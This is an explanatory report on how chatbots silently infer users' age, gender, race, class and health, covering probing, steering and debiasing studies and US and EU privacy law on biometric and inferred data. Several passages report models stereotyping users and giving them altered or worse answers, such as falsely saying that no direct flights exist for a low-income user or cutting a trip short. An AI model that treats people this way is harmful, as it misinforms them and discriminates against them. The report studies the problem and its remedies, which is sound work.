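
Here x is the list of activations, θ the list of weights, and θ·x the total. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and a probe for "woman" had the weights 0.6 and 0.8. If the activations are 1 and −2, the total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1, and the probability is 27%.

For every trait, the probes classified at least 94% of the test conversations correctly. However, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, got almost the same accuracy without a language model, using a classifier based only on the words and letter sequences in the conversations.

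| Trait | Categories | Chen and colleagues' probe | Garg's wording classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 2 | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 3 | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 97% | 96% |

The instructions for writing the conversations called for the trait to show, so the wording revealed it. Chen and colleagues point out that the probes became more accurate in deeper layers, which suggests that they detect more than the raw text. That is a fair argument, but a score of 98% is weak evidence of this when counting words achieves the same score. Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out that Llama 2 represents its user.

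### Changing the trait

Better evidence comes from changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes its reply:

x′ = x + N·v

Here v is the direction, often the probe's own weights, and N is the strength. In the two-number example, adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) changes the activations from (1, −2) to (2.8, 0.4). The probe's total rises from −1 to 2, and its probability of "woman" rises from 27% to 88%. The later layers then use the changed activations, even though the user's words are the same.

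For each trait, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered Llama 2 in opposite directions, for example towards "male" and "female", and had GPT-4 judge which answer came from which direction. GPT-4 was right for 93% of the gender questions, 97% of those on socioeconomic status, and all of those on age and education. The best directions for steering came from a second set of probes, trained on the end of the user's own message, even though these probes were slightly worse at reading the traits.

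Steering sometimes changed the factual claims in an answer. When asked about travel to Hawaii, Llama 2 first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its picture of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that no direct flights were available. A traveller with little money may prefer a cheaper connecting flight, but income doesn't affect whether direct flights exist.

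### Showing users the guess

Chen and colleagues built the probes into a dashboard called TalkTuner. It showed the most likely category for each trait beside the chat, along with a confidence percentage. Users could set a category to 0% or 100% and have the chatbot answer again. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan.

After six turns, the dashboard correctly identified participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, well below the probes' scores on invented conversations. Averaged over all turns, its accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, but with only eight men and eleven women, the gap may be due to chance. One man who kept getting suggestions for dresses saw that the dashboard had misclassified him as female, which explained the suggestions.

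Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three people got more detailed answers after choosing "male". Another participant, a woman, also got better answers that way and said it saddened her that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

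Participants wanted to see the guesses, rating their desire to do so 6.1 out of 7 on average, although five called it uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. They tended to trust the chatbot more when its guesses were right and less when they uncovered stereotypes. All 19 had degrees, and most were students or researchers, so the study is weak evidence of how people with less education would feel about seeing themselves labeled that way on screen. One participant noted that a poor user might dislike having to select "low" to correct the system.

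### When hobbies outweigh a stated identity

The invented conversations expressed many traits through stereotypes, so Chen and colleagues' probes can't show how much a stereotype alone affects a model. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained their probes only on introductions in which a user either stated a trait ("I am a 16-year-old") or revealed nothing. They generated 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them through three open models. In each conversation, the user introduced themselves and asked six questions about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of them stereotypically linked to a group.

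When users had not stated their race, stereotypically Asian interests raised the share of conversations that the probe on Google's Gemma 2 labelled "Asian" from 7.4% to 98.8%. For Llama 3.1, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked direct questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of cases. But when a user with such interests asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama filled it with Korean street food and K-pop.

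Stating an identity helped, but it did not always override the stereotype. For non-binary users, white users and people with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in only 24% to 39%. Llama was more stable, though its probe still predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a man states his gender and then talks about designing clothes, and Gemma responds as if he were a woman.

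Neplenbroek and colleagues corrected this by steering each model towards the identity the user had stated. By the end of the conversation, the steered models rated that identity as the most probable in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. With too much steering, the answers degraded until they contained only the group's name.

Silent inference mostly concerns users who haven't said who they are, and the correction worked less well for them than for users who had. When the question was indirect, steering towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often.

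### Weaker signals in real conversations

Few people bring up six stereotyped interests in a row. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested real conversations from two public collections in which users had reported their own traits. Probes on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 usually beat guessing, but even the best had F1 scores of only about 0.4 when choosing among all the categories of a trait, and about 0.7 when choosing between two groups of equal size. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, was asked to name the traits directly and did better than always choosing the largest group for only two of seven traits, gender and proficiency in English. Zaman and Garimella's better results for gender came from whole chat histories, whereas each of these guesses used a single conversation.

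Gemma's salary advice depended more on the topic of a conversation than on the user's group. When two users from the same group had discussed the same topic, its recommendations for them differed by $1,494 on average. Choosing users from different groups increased the difference by $14, and choosing different topics increased it by $184. Gemma recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about looking for work. Younger people discuss job searches more, so they can get lower figures even if the model never infers their age. A dashboard of inferred traits would not reveal this problem, because every trait on it could be correct.

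A probe's score also depends on the kind of messages it was trained on. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on messages that stated or strongly signalled a trait. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72. The test compared the probes' outputs with the model's own multiple-choice guesses about the user, so a perfect score would not mean that the guesses were true. Those guesses are still the right target for a dashboard, which is meant to show what the model has guessed.

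### Removing the effect of a cue

Yan and colleagues looked for what inside the model caused the changes in film recommendations described earlier. They ran each conversation through the model with and without cues to race, gender or age, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at the last token of the user's request. To find which layers mattered, they copied activations from one run into the other and observed how the output changed.

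In those layers, the size of the difference often predicted how much the recommendations changed. The strongest correlation was 0.87, for Llama 3 with cues suggesting an Asian user, so the internal difference accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in recommendation changes across the 50 conversations. Cues suggesting a white user did not change the recommendations, and the correlation for them was never above 0.34. When a conversation contained cues to two traits, the internal differences roughly added up, but the film recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate effects.

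The researchers then tried to remove the effect of each trait by subtracting its direction from the activations:

x′ = x − α(v·x)v

Here v is a direction of length 1, and α is the strength. In the earlier example, the activations (2.8, 0.4) have a component of 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A strength of 1 reduces this component to zero, but a strength of 5 changes it to −8. Yan and colleagues got many of their largest effects at a strength of 5, where the method reverses the signal rather than erasing it.

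In conversations with cues to race and age, removing the race direction from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at that strength cut the share of films associated with the user's race by 0.128, or about two-thirds of one film in a list of five. Subtracting a random direction made almost no difference. The best result came from Mistral 7B, where removing the gender direction cut the share of gender-associated films by 0.169 and left the share of race-associated films almost unchanged. But the targeted films became significantly less common in only seven of 18 settings, and the other trait's films stayed the same in only three of those seven.

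General ability fell only slightly. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by at most 2.8 points at a strength of 5 and stayed within 0.6 points of the original at a strength of 1. A less visible drawback is that removing the age direction could stop a model from recommending suitable films to a child.

Telling the model to ignore a trait was easier than subtracting the direction, but less effective. On Qwen, subtracting the direction changed the recommendations 2.5 to 9.2 times as much as the instruction did. On Mistral, the instruction sometimes moved the recommendations further towards the stereotype.

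These experiments don't prove that the models had inferred anyone's race. A person who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because the conversation is about Kwanzaa, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the trait. Either way, a user who wanted a comedy gets the same recommendations. But the evidence wouldn't justify a dashboard that displayed "race: Black" for that user.

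### What a reading can miss or expose

A probe can also find information that has almost no effect on the answers. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, had Mistral 7B predict how various groups of Americans would answer survey questions. In parts of the model, the distances between groups correlated with their real differences in opinion, at up to 0.63. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their average error. The prompts stated the identities, so this was not a test of silent inference. The result is still a good reason to check that changing a trait changes the answers before telling users that the trait matters.

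A low probe score doesn't show that a model has no internal representation of a trait, either. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives the example of an auditor whose probe scores 0.70 on realistic text but 0.55, close to the chance level of 0.5, on a smaller sample of 100 sentences. The model is the same in both tests, but the second test has too little data and too few clues.

Outsiders can't run any of these tests on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the companies don't release the models or their activations, but the companies can examine the activations themselves. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions can include a user's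 gender or occupation when the context suggests it.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, and the team then found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in other languages. But the descriptions can contain false details, such as the name of a king whom the text never mentions, so a company that showed them to users would sometimes give them false information.

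Correcting a model's guess about one trait may also change its guesses about others. When Holmov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 towards a different value of one trait, the model's guess about that trait changed in 78% of tests, but its guesses about the other 12 traits changed 37% of the time on average. A user who clicks "male" might therefore change the model's guess about his education without knowing it.

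A dashboard creates its own privacy risk because it turns activations that would otherwise disappear after the reply into a label that a company can store. Three participants in Chen and colleagues' study worried that advertisers might get such labels. The dashboard can also reveal a trait to someone else who sees the screen, as prenatal advice could on a shared tablet. Hiding the dashboard until the user opens it would help, but not if a parent or partner insists on seeing it.

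### Simpler remedies

An agent can ask the user instead of guessing, which works on any model and needs no access to its activations. The best question is usually about the need, not the trait. A chatbot helping with a party outfit can ask whether the user would like a suit or a dress without knowing the user's gender. One helping to plan a holiday can ask about the budget instead of guessing the user's social class. Asking once may not be enough, since Neplenbroek and colleagues found that stereotypes later in a conversation can outweigh an identity the user has stated. The agent may need to remember the user's answer and check its later replies against it.

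A chatbot can also answer without assuming anything about the user, but a general instruction doesn't reliably make it do so. In a 2026 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues told models not to base advice on any characteristics of the user, and this worked only for political questions. More specific instructions might work better, such as telling the model to base salary advice only on the job, the location and the applicant's experience. When the answer depends on a trait, the chatbot can cover each possibility, though this makes the reply longer.

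If a guess would save the user time, the agent can state it. When a chatbot writes "I've kept this to eight days to save money", the user can ask for the other two days back. However, the agent may leave out the assumption that mattered, for the same reason that a chatbot's answer is unreliable when a user asks what it has guessed. Stating an assumption is more useful when the agent writes it down first and bases the answer on it, because the user can then check the answer against the assumption.

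Editable memory, such as ChatGPT's, lets users change only what the chatbot has stored. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* distinguishes these stored facts from the conclusions a model draws from them. When a user asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, they mention one illness, but the model may also infer that they have a chronic condition or a difficult manager. Deleting a stored fact doesn't stop the model from drawing the same conclusion from other messages.

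The researchers therefore built a tool that shows the inferences about a user and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users examined 215 inferences from their own histories. They were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable, usually because it misrepresented them or they didn't think ChatGPT needed to know it. People willing to share their chat histories with researchers may worry less about such inferences than most users do.

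*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a research assistant with a similar page, where users can edit or switch off the model's inferences about them. In an early trial, participants preferred the personalised reports to the generic ones, but many wanted more transparency, and one wanted to know how the system had made its inferences.

People want to control who uses an agent's inferences about them, as well as to correct those inferences. Some participants in the ChatGPT study were happy to keep an accurate inference as long as they could restrict who used it. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's company using such inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps doing so. An "edit" button doesn't let them set those restrictions, so an agent also needs a separate permission for each use.

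## American law on biometric data and inferences

People in the United States who want to control what an agent guesses about them depend mostly on state law, because Congress has passed no comprehensive privacy statute. Illinois has the strictest law on face and voice scans, but courts disagree about whether it covers software that guesses age or gender without identifying the person. The Illinois law doesn't cover guesses from typed words, though laws in California and Washington do.

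### What the Illinois Act requires

Ferrero (2025), in *Identifiable to Whom*, traces the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) to the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint and stored thousands of their prints. Lawmakers worried that people could not replace a stolen fingerprint as they could a stolen card number. Nobody used the law in court until 2015, but people have filed several thousand lawsuits under it since 2018.

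The Act protects biometric identifiers and biometric information. A biometric identifier is a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. Biometric information is anything based on an identifier and used to identify a person. The Act excludes photographs, writing samples, demographic data, and physical descriptions such as height or eye colour. A selfie is therefore not an identifier, but a scan that measures the face in it may be. An estimated age is probably just demographic data, so a lawsuit over age estimation has to target the scan.

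Before collecting an identifier, a company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long. It must also get a written release, which since August 2024 can be an electronic signature. It must publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data and usually needs consent to share it. Persona's promise to delete selfies within seven days is well within the time limit, but prompt deletion doesn't excuse a company that never got a release.

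The Act doesn't apply to government agencies, their contractors when working for them, or financial institutions covered by federal privacy law. It also excludes information captured from patients in a health care setting. In July 2026 a federal appeals court narrowed the health care exclusion in a case against an online seller of glasses, according to Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*. A company that offers a health chatbot may therefore have trouble relying on that exclusion.

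Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue. The damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or the actual loss if that is greater, plus legal fees. The fixed sums matter because few people could prove their loss from an unauthorised face scan.

### From one payment per scan to one per person

In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a company broke the law again each time it scanned the same person. The case concerned White Castle, a restaurant chain whose employees scanned their fingerprints at work. The court recognised that damages could become enormous and asked the legislature to clarify its intent, as Password Protected's *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses by Holding BIPA Damages Amendment* (2026) recounts.

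Illinois amended the Act in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, for which that person can recover damages only once. A user who took ten selfies for an unlawful age check could have sought $10,000 for negligence under the old rule but can now seek only $1,000. A company with 100,000 such users in Illinois would still face a claim for $100 million.

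"One payment per person" slightly simplifies the amendment, which has separate provisions for collecting data and disclosing it. The disclosure provision limits recovery for repeated disclosures to the same recipient. A user might therefore argue that a chatbot company owes her one payment for scanning her face and another for sending the scan to a contractor.

The amendment doesn't say whether it applies to earlier violations. On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that it applies to cases already pending when the legislature passed it. One plaintiff, Reginald Clay, alleged that the railway company Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could have sought $7.5 million, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively, Reversing Three Illinois Federal Court*.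 The judges reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, not companies' duties. State courts could still disagree, as Illinois appellate courts had not yet addressed the question, according to Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

### Is a guess about age or gender covered?

Suppose a chatbot estimates a user's age from a selfie and never tries to find out who she is. It arguably still needs a written release, because software that measures her face has made a scan of face geometry, which is on the list of biometric identifiers. The definition of biometric information contains the words "used to identify an individual", but the definition of a biometric identifier doesn't, which suggests that lawmakers left them out on purpose. In 2024, two federal trial judges in Illinois rejected the view that an identifier must be able to single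 out a particular person.

Judge Ryan Nelson (2024), in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, took the opposite view for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software found the faces in each picture, standardised them, and turned each one into a string of numbers called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's Facebook friends to suggest whom to tag, then deleted it a fraction of a second after creating it. According to Meta's evidence, nobody could work backwards from the numbers to a person.

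Zellmer replied that a face signature could predict age and gender. Nelson answered that gender only narrows the possibilities to about half the population, and that adding age still doesn't identify someone. The software was also unreliable, since it had matched Zellmer to a woman. The court held that an "identifier" must be able to identify someone, because that is the word's ordinary meaning and because everything on the statute's list is unique to a person. The statute therefore didn't cover Zellmer's face signature.

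This decision is the closest any appeals court has come to ruling on age estimation, and it favours companies. The court's reasoning is more convincing for software built only to estimate age than for Facebook's, which created face signatures to recognise people. A signature could identify anyone whose template Facebook had stored, and it failed to identify Zellmer because Facebook had no template of him.

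The ruling doesn't exempt every age check that reports only a number. Nelson relied on an earlier Illinois decision, *Hazlitt v. Apple*. Apple argued that it didn't use its face scans to identify anyone, but the trial judge held that the law applies if a company *could* use them that way. An age estimator that creates a reusable face template before reporting "24" might therefore be covered, even if the company discards the template. To defend itself, the company would need to show what its software computes along the way, which a user can't see from the result.

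Once a company attaches an age estimate to an account, the claim that it can estimate age without collecting personal information is hard to maintain. The industry usually leaves this out. In Privacy Daily's *Industry Groups Note Age Estimation's Role in Privacy Compliance* (2025), the director of CARU, a self-regulatory body for children's advertising, makes that claim, and Meta has given a similar assurance.

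### Identifiable by whom?

Some trial courts also require that the company collecting the scan itself be able to identify the person. In a case about passport photographs at CVS, a pharmacy chain, the plaintiffs' first complaint failed because it didn't allege that CVS had their names or contact details. They amended it to say that they had typed their names, email addresses and phone numbers into a terminal before the scan, and the case went ahead.

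Ferrero argues that this condition would severely weaken the Act, because a company could scan millions of strangers and pass the results to a data broker that could name them. Ferrero would apply the Act whenever anyone could use the scan to identify the person, but accepts the Ninth Circuit's view that it does not cover data revealing only age or gender.

The condition gives little protection to a chatbot company, which usually has its users' email addresses and often their names. In 2024, the judge in *Hartman v. Meta* refused to dismiss a claim about filters that place cat whiskers or other effects on a user's face. Meta said its software only estimated where parts of a face were and could not identify anyone. The judge thought this might prove true, but that a scan of where someone's features are could plausibly identify them. The plaintiffs had also given Meta usernames when they created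 accounts. Goldman (2024), in *Augmented Reality Filters May Violate Privacy Law*, notes that software has to compute face geometry to place the whiskers. An age estimator that locates a user's eyes and mouth could face the same argument, at least until the company produced evidence about how it works.

Neither the Illinois Supreme Court nor the legislature has settled what an identifier must be able to do. Goldman (2024) points out in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* that the Ninth Circuit isn't the usual authority on an Illinois statute. The Seventh Circuit could have addressed the question in a 2026 case against Samsung but assumed, without deciding, that the statute covered the face data.

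A case against Hyundai over cameras that monitor drivers could have wider consequences. At a hearing in February 2026, the Seventh Circuit's judges seemed doubtful that Hyundai controlled the data, but one suggested that the Illinois Supreme Court might need to answer a question in the case (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. May Seek Ill. Justices' Input In Hyundai BIPA Row*). Like an age estimator, a camera that checks whether a driver is sleepy doesn't need to know the person's name.

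### Suits over selfie checks

Companies that check ages have faced claims under the Illinois Act for years, though none of the cases below has produced a clear ruling on age estimation alone. Insurance Journal (2019) reported a suit against the vaping company Juul over its use of biometrics to check that online customers were old enough to buy. A 2021 suit challenged the selfie checks that OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, used to confirm the age and identity of people who post there. Identity checks are easier to bring under the Act than age estimates because they are meant to link a face to a particular person.

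The case closest to the central question was against Yoti, which makes age-estimation software. Biometric Update's *Busy start to the year for BIPA could get busier with genetics* reports that Yoti won a dismissal. Yoti had argued that the plaintiff was told what its age estimation involved and used it voluntarily, that it was only a service provider, and that the Act was unconstitutional. The report doesn't say which argument succeeded, so the dismissal is weak evidence that age estimates are exempt.

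Wood and Bott (2024) report in *ID Service Can't Avoid Roblox Player's BIPA Claims* that a federal judge in Illinois allowed a child to proceed with a claim against Roblox's identity-checking company in October 2024. The child had uploaded a selfie to register with Roblox. The case could matter to chatbot companies that send their users to an outside checker, since the checker may have to defend a lawsuit separately.

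Laws that require age checks make it harder for companies to comply with biometric privacy laws. Goldman suggests in *Do Mandatory Age Verification Laws Conflict with Biometric Privacy Laws* that if California requires age checks and Illinois bans the main ways of doing them, companies might challenge the laws as an unconstitutional burden on trade between states. But the Illinois Act allows face scans with a written release, so calling it a ban overstates the conflict. Children are a harder problem, because the release must come from the person or a legally authorised representative, and a company may not know that it needs a parent's signature until it has made the scan.

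### Voice agents and chatbots

Voice cases depend on the difference between a recording and a voiceprint, a set of measurements that can distinguish one speaker from another. According to Paul Hastings' *Double Trouble*, the plaintiffs in two suits concerning Fireflies.ai and Otter.ai allege that the companies' meeting transcription software makes voiceprints to work out who said what, without proper notice or consent. If the software works this way, it uses voiceprints to tell people apart, so the problem in *Zellmer* doesn't arise.

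Other plaintiffs object to the use of voices to train AI. Baird Holm's *Evolving AI Claims* (2026) reports that a group of journalists, podcasters and voice actors sued Google on 11 May 2026 under the Illinois Act and other laws. The law firm BLB&G (2026) describes similar suits against Meta and NVIDIA over voiceprints from public audio. Courts in these cases could decide when a speech model's internal measurements count as a voiceprint, which they would also have to decide in a claim over gender guessing.

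Newer lawsuits target chatbots that edit pictures. A suit filed in 2026 accuses Google of breaking the Act when its Gemini chatbot handles photographs of users' faces. A proposed class action makes a similar claim about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*. A general chatbot can do many things with one selfie, such as removing a hat or guessing an age, so a company can't assume that its liability depends only on what the user asked for.

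### Scans that stay on the phone

A company has a stronger defence if it never controls the data. In the Samsung case, users complained that an app on their phones scanned their photographs and made face templates to group pictures of the same person. The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal because the users hadn't plausibly alleged that Samsung could access the templates, which stayed on their phones. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) describes the court's comparison of Samsung to a company that sells a drawing aid but doesn't control the portraits its customers make.

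Under the ruling, a company has a stronger defence if its age checks run on the user's own phone, because it could argue that it never obtained a scan. It would lose this defence if it uploaded the user's selfie to its own servers, as most chatbots do with pictures.

### Texas and other states

Texas's biometric law covers almost the same identifiers as Illinois's, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Before capturing an identifier, companies must tell people and get their consent, though not necessarily in writing. Google paid Texas $1.375 billion in 2025 to settle claims that included capturing voiceprints and face geometry through Google Photos and Google Assistant, according to Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), the filing in the journalists' case. An amendment in force since January 2026 exempts much of the development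 and supply of AI systems unless someone uses the system to identify a specific person. A company that only estimates ages therefore has a clearer defence in Texas than in Illinois.

Several other states refer to identification in their definitions of biometric data. Ferrero quotes laws in Virginia, Connecticut and Utah that cover biometric data used to identify a specific individual. California's definition of biometric information refers to establishing a person's identity.

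### Why typed words fall outside

A person who types to a chatbot gives it no face or voice to scan, and the Illinois Act expressly excludes writing samples and demographic data. A company would therefore need no written release in Illinois to use Zaman and Garimella's model, which guessed gender and country from stored ChatGPT histories, even when its guesses were right. The same company might need a release to scan a selfie, even if the scan produced a much vaguer guess.

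This follows from the purpose of the Illinois law, which was to protect measurements that people can't change if a thief copies them. A guess that someone is pregnant poses a different risk. It can harm her as soon as one other person learns of it, even though it will be out of date within a year. Protecting her requires a law that covers the conclusion a company reaches, whatever data it started from.

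### California treats some guesses as personal information

The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2020, counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to create a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. In March 2022, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion concluding that people who ask a business for their data are entitled to see these inferences, even if the business generated them itself or drew them from public records. The business doesn't have to reveal the algorithm behind them, and it may withhold anything it can show is a trade secret.

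If a chatbot company labels a user "woman, 25 to 34, probably expecting" and uses the label to choose what she sees, the label is an inference in a profile under that definition, and she can ask to see it. If the chatbot guesses that she lives in a cold place while recommending a coat, and the company keeps no record, the guess may not be part of a profile. Bonta's opinion makes a similar distinction, using the example of a business that works out a customer's full postal code for a delivery. The opinion carries weight with courts but doesn't bind them.

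Since January 2023, Californians have also had the right to ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information, which should include a wrong guess in a profile. Their right to deletion is narrower, because it covers only information the business collected from them, and a business can argue that it produced the inference itself. A user might therefore be able to have "man" corrected to "woman" but not have the gender entry deleted.

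The law gives extra protection to certain kinds of sensitive information, including health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation but not age or gender as such. People can tell a business to limit its use of this information to certain purposes, such as providing the service they asked for. This right applies only if the business collects or uses the information to infer characteristics about them.

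California's rules on automated decisions cover some of the ways companies use inferred traits. The regulations, approved in September 2025, apply to businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions. These are decisions to provide or deny loans, housing, education, jobs or health care, and some decisions about pay. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify affected people beforehand, give them a way to find out how the technology reached its result, and in many cases let them opt out. An employer whose agent rejects applicants without human review would have to comply. The salary advice that Born and colleagues tested probably falls outside the rules, because a chatbot that suggests a lower target to a woman hasn't decided her pay. The rules also don't cover choosing which adverts to show her.

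The California Act applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as handling the data of 100,000 residents or households. It exempts much medical and financial data that other laws already protect. The attorney general and a dedicated privacy agency enforce it. The base penalties are $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional or involves children under 16. Individuals can sue over certain data breaches, but not because a company refused to show them an inference.

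### Washington protects inferred health data

Washington's My Health My Data Act applies to most companies that do business in the state. It took effect for larger companies in March 2024 and for small businesses that June. It protects information that a company can reasonably link to someone and that identifies their past, present or future health, including reproductive health. This expressly includes health information that a company derives from other data, for example with algorithms or machine learning. In an example from the state attorney general's guidance, the "pregnancy prediction score" that a retailer gave shoppers is health data, even if the purchases it was based on were ordinary.

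A company needs consent to collect this data unless it needs the data to provide something the person has requested. It needs separate consent to share the data for other purposes, and a signed authorisation to sell it. People can ask what data a company holds about them and have it deleted. The law exempts government agencies and data covered by federal health privacy rules, which usually don't apply to a general chatbot. Both the attorney general and individuals can sue under the state's consumer protection law, but an individual must show an injury to their business or property, which is difficult for someone who has suffered only embarrassment.

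Washington also counts some biometric data as health data. Its definition includes face images and voice recordings from which software could extract an identifying template, and typing rhythms that contain identifying information. The law is potentially broader than the Illinois Act, since it might cover a company that holds a recording even if no one has extracted a template from it.

### Three guesses by one agent

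Suppose the same assistant estimates a user's age from a selfie, guesses her gender from her voice, and infers from typed questions about nausea and vitamins that she is pregnant. The table shows how each state law described above would probably apply if she lived in that state.

| Guess | Illinois | Texas | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from a selfie | Disputed; covered if the scan could identify her | Probably exempt if nobody uses the system to identify her | Covered if the estimate goes into a profile | Possibly covered, because of the face image |
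| Gender from a voice | Covered only if the software makes a voiceprint | Probably exempt on the same condition | Covered if the guess goes into a profile | Possibly covered, because of the recording |
| Pregnancy from typed questions | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the guess goes into a profile, with extra protection for health | Covered as inferred health data |

An Illinois company would be wise to get a written release for the selfie, however it reads *Zellmer*. The form costs little, and the company may need a face template later if the user disputes the estimate and has to show that she matches her ID photo.

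Inferring a user's gender from their voice is harder to classify. Thebaud and colleagues found that GPT-4o's audio model was far better at recognising gender than at matching speakers. A company could cite this finding to argue that its own model infers gender without making a voiceprint. That argument would be much weaker if the assistant also learned to recognise each member of a household by voice.

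The pregnancy guess is the most sensitive of the three, and the biometric laws don't cover it. In Washington, the company could argue that it needed to consider pregnancy to answer a question about nausea safely, but that wouldn't justify keeping the guess to choose adverts for prams. In California, the user could ask to see the guess and might be able to limit its use, but she would have to know to ask. Her request would also reveal nothing if the model had inferred the pregnancy while writing its reply and the company had stored only the conversation.

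## European law on inferred sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, protects any information relating to a person who can be identified, and a chatbot company can identify most of its users from their accounts. The law covers information the company infers as well as information the user supplies, so it applies to an age guessed from a selfie, a gender guessed from a voice or a pregnancy guessed from typed questions. The company needs a legal ground for using this information, such as consent, a contract with the user, or a "legitimate interest" of its own that the user's interests do not outweigh.

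Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special-category data unless an exception applies. These include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health, genetics, sex life or sexual orientation. A legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions, so a company that wants to infer its users' religion will usually need their explicit consent.

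Article 9 of the GDPR does not list age or gender as sensitive data. It covers biometric data only when someone uses them to identify a person, so a selfie check that only estimates age normally falls outside it. The GDPR states this condition explicitly, while American judges still disagree about whether it applies under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act.

### Sensitive by deduction

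Few users tell a chatbot their religion outright, so it matters whether Article 9 also covers data that reveals it only indirectly. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on this in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and the declarations were published online. The authorities had sanctioned the applicant for not filing one.

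A reader can usually deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, and the CJEU held that this was enough to bring the name under Article 9 of the GDPR, even though it isn't sensitive in itself. According to Pinsent Masons' *Data attributes revealing sensitive personal data can be ‘special category’ data*, Article 9 covers any data from which somebody can learn a sensitive trait by comparison or deduction.

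That deduction was nearly certain, whereas a chatbot's guesses seldom are. The CJEU dealt with weaker evidence in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023). Facebook recorded its users' visits to other websites and apps, including some on subjects listed in Article 9, and linked the visits to their accounts. Germany's competition authority ruled against the terms of use that allowed this in 2019. The CJEU held that such records can be special-category data even if the user typed nothing into the site, and left the German court to decide whether these records revealed any sensitive information.

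Under the same judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. An estimated age is not special-category data, but an age predictor that uses the topics of people's conversations has to process what they write about their illnesses. OpenAI might therefore need an Article 9 exception to predict age. The CJEU has not considered a case like this.

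### Whether a wrong guess is protected

Suppose a chatbot company labels 1,000 users as Muslim and is right about 300 of them. Under the CJEU's Meta judgment, the ban on processing sensitive data also covers the other 700, because it applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The court reasoned that any processing of such data puts people's fundamental rights at significant risk.

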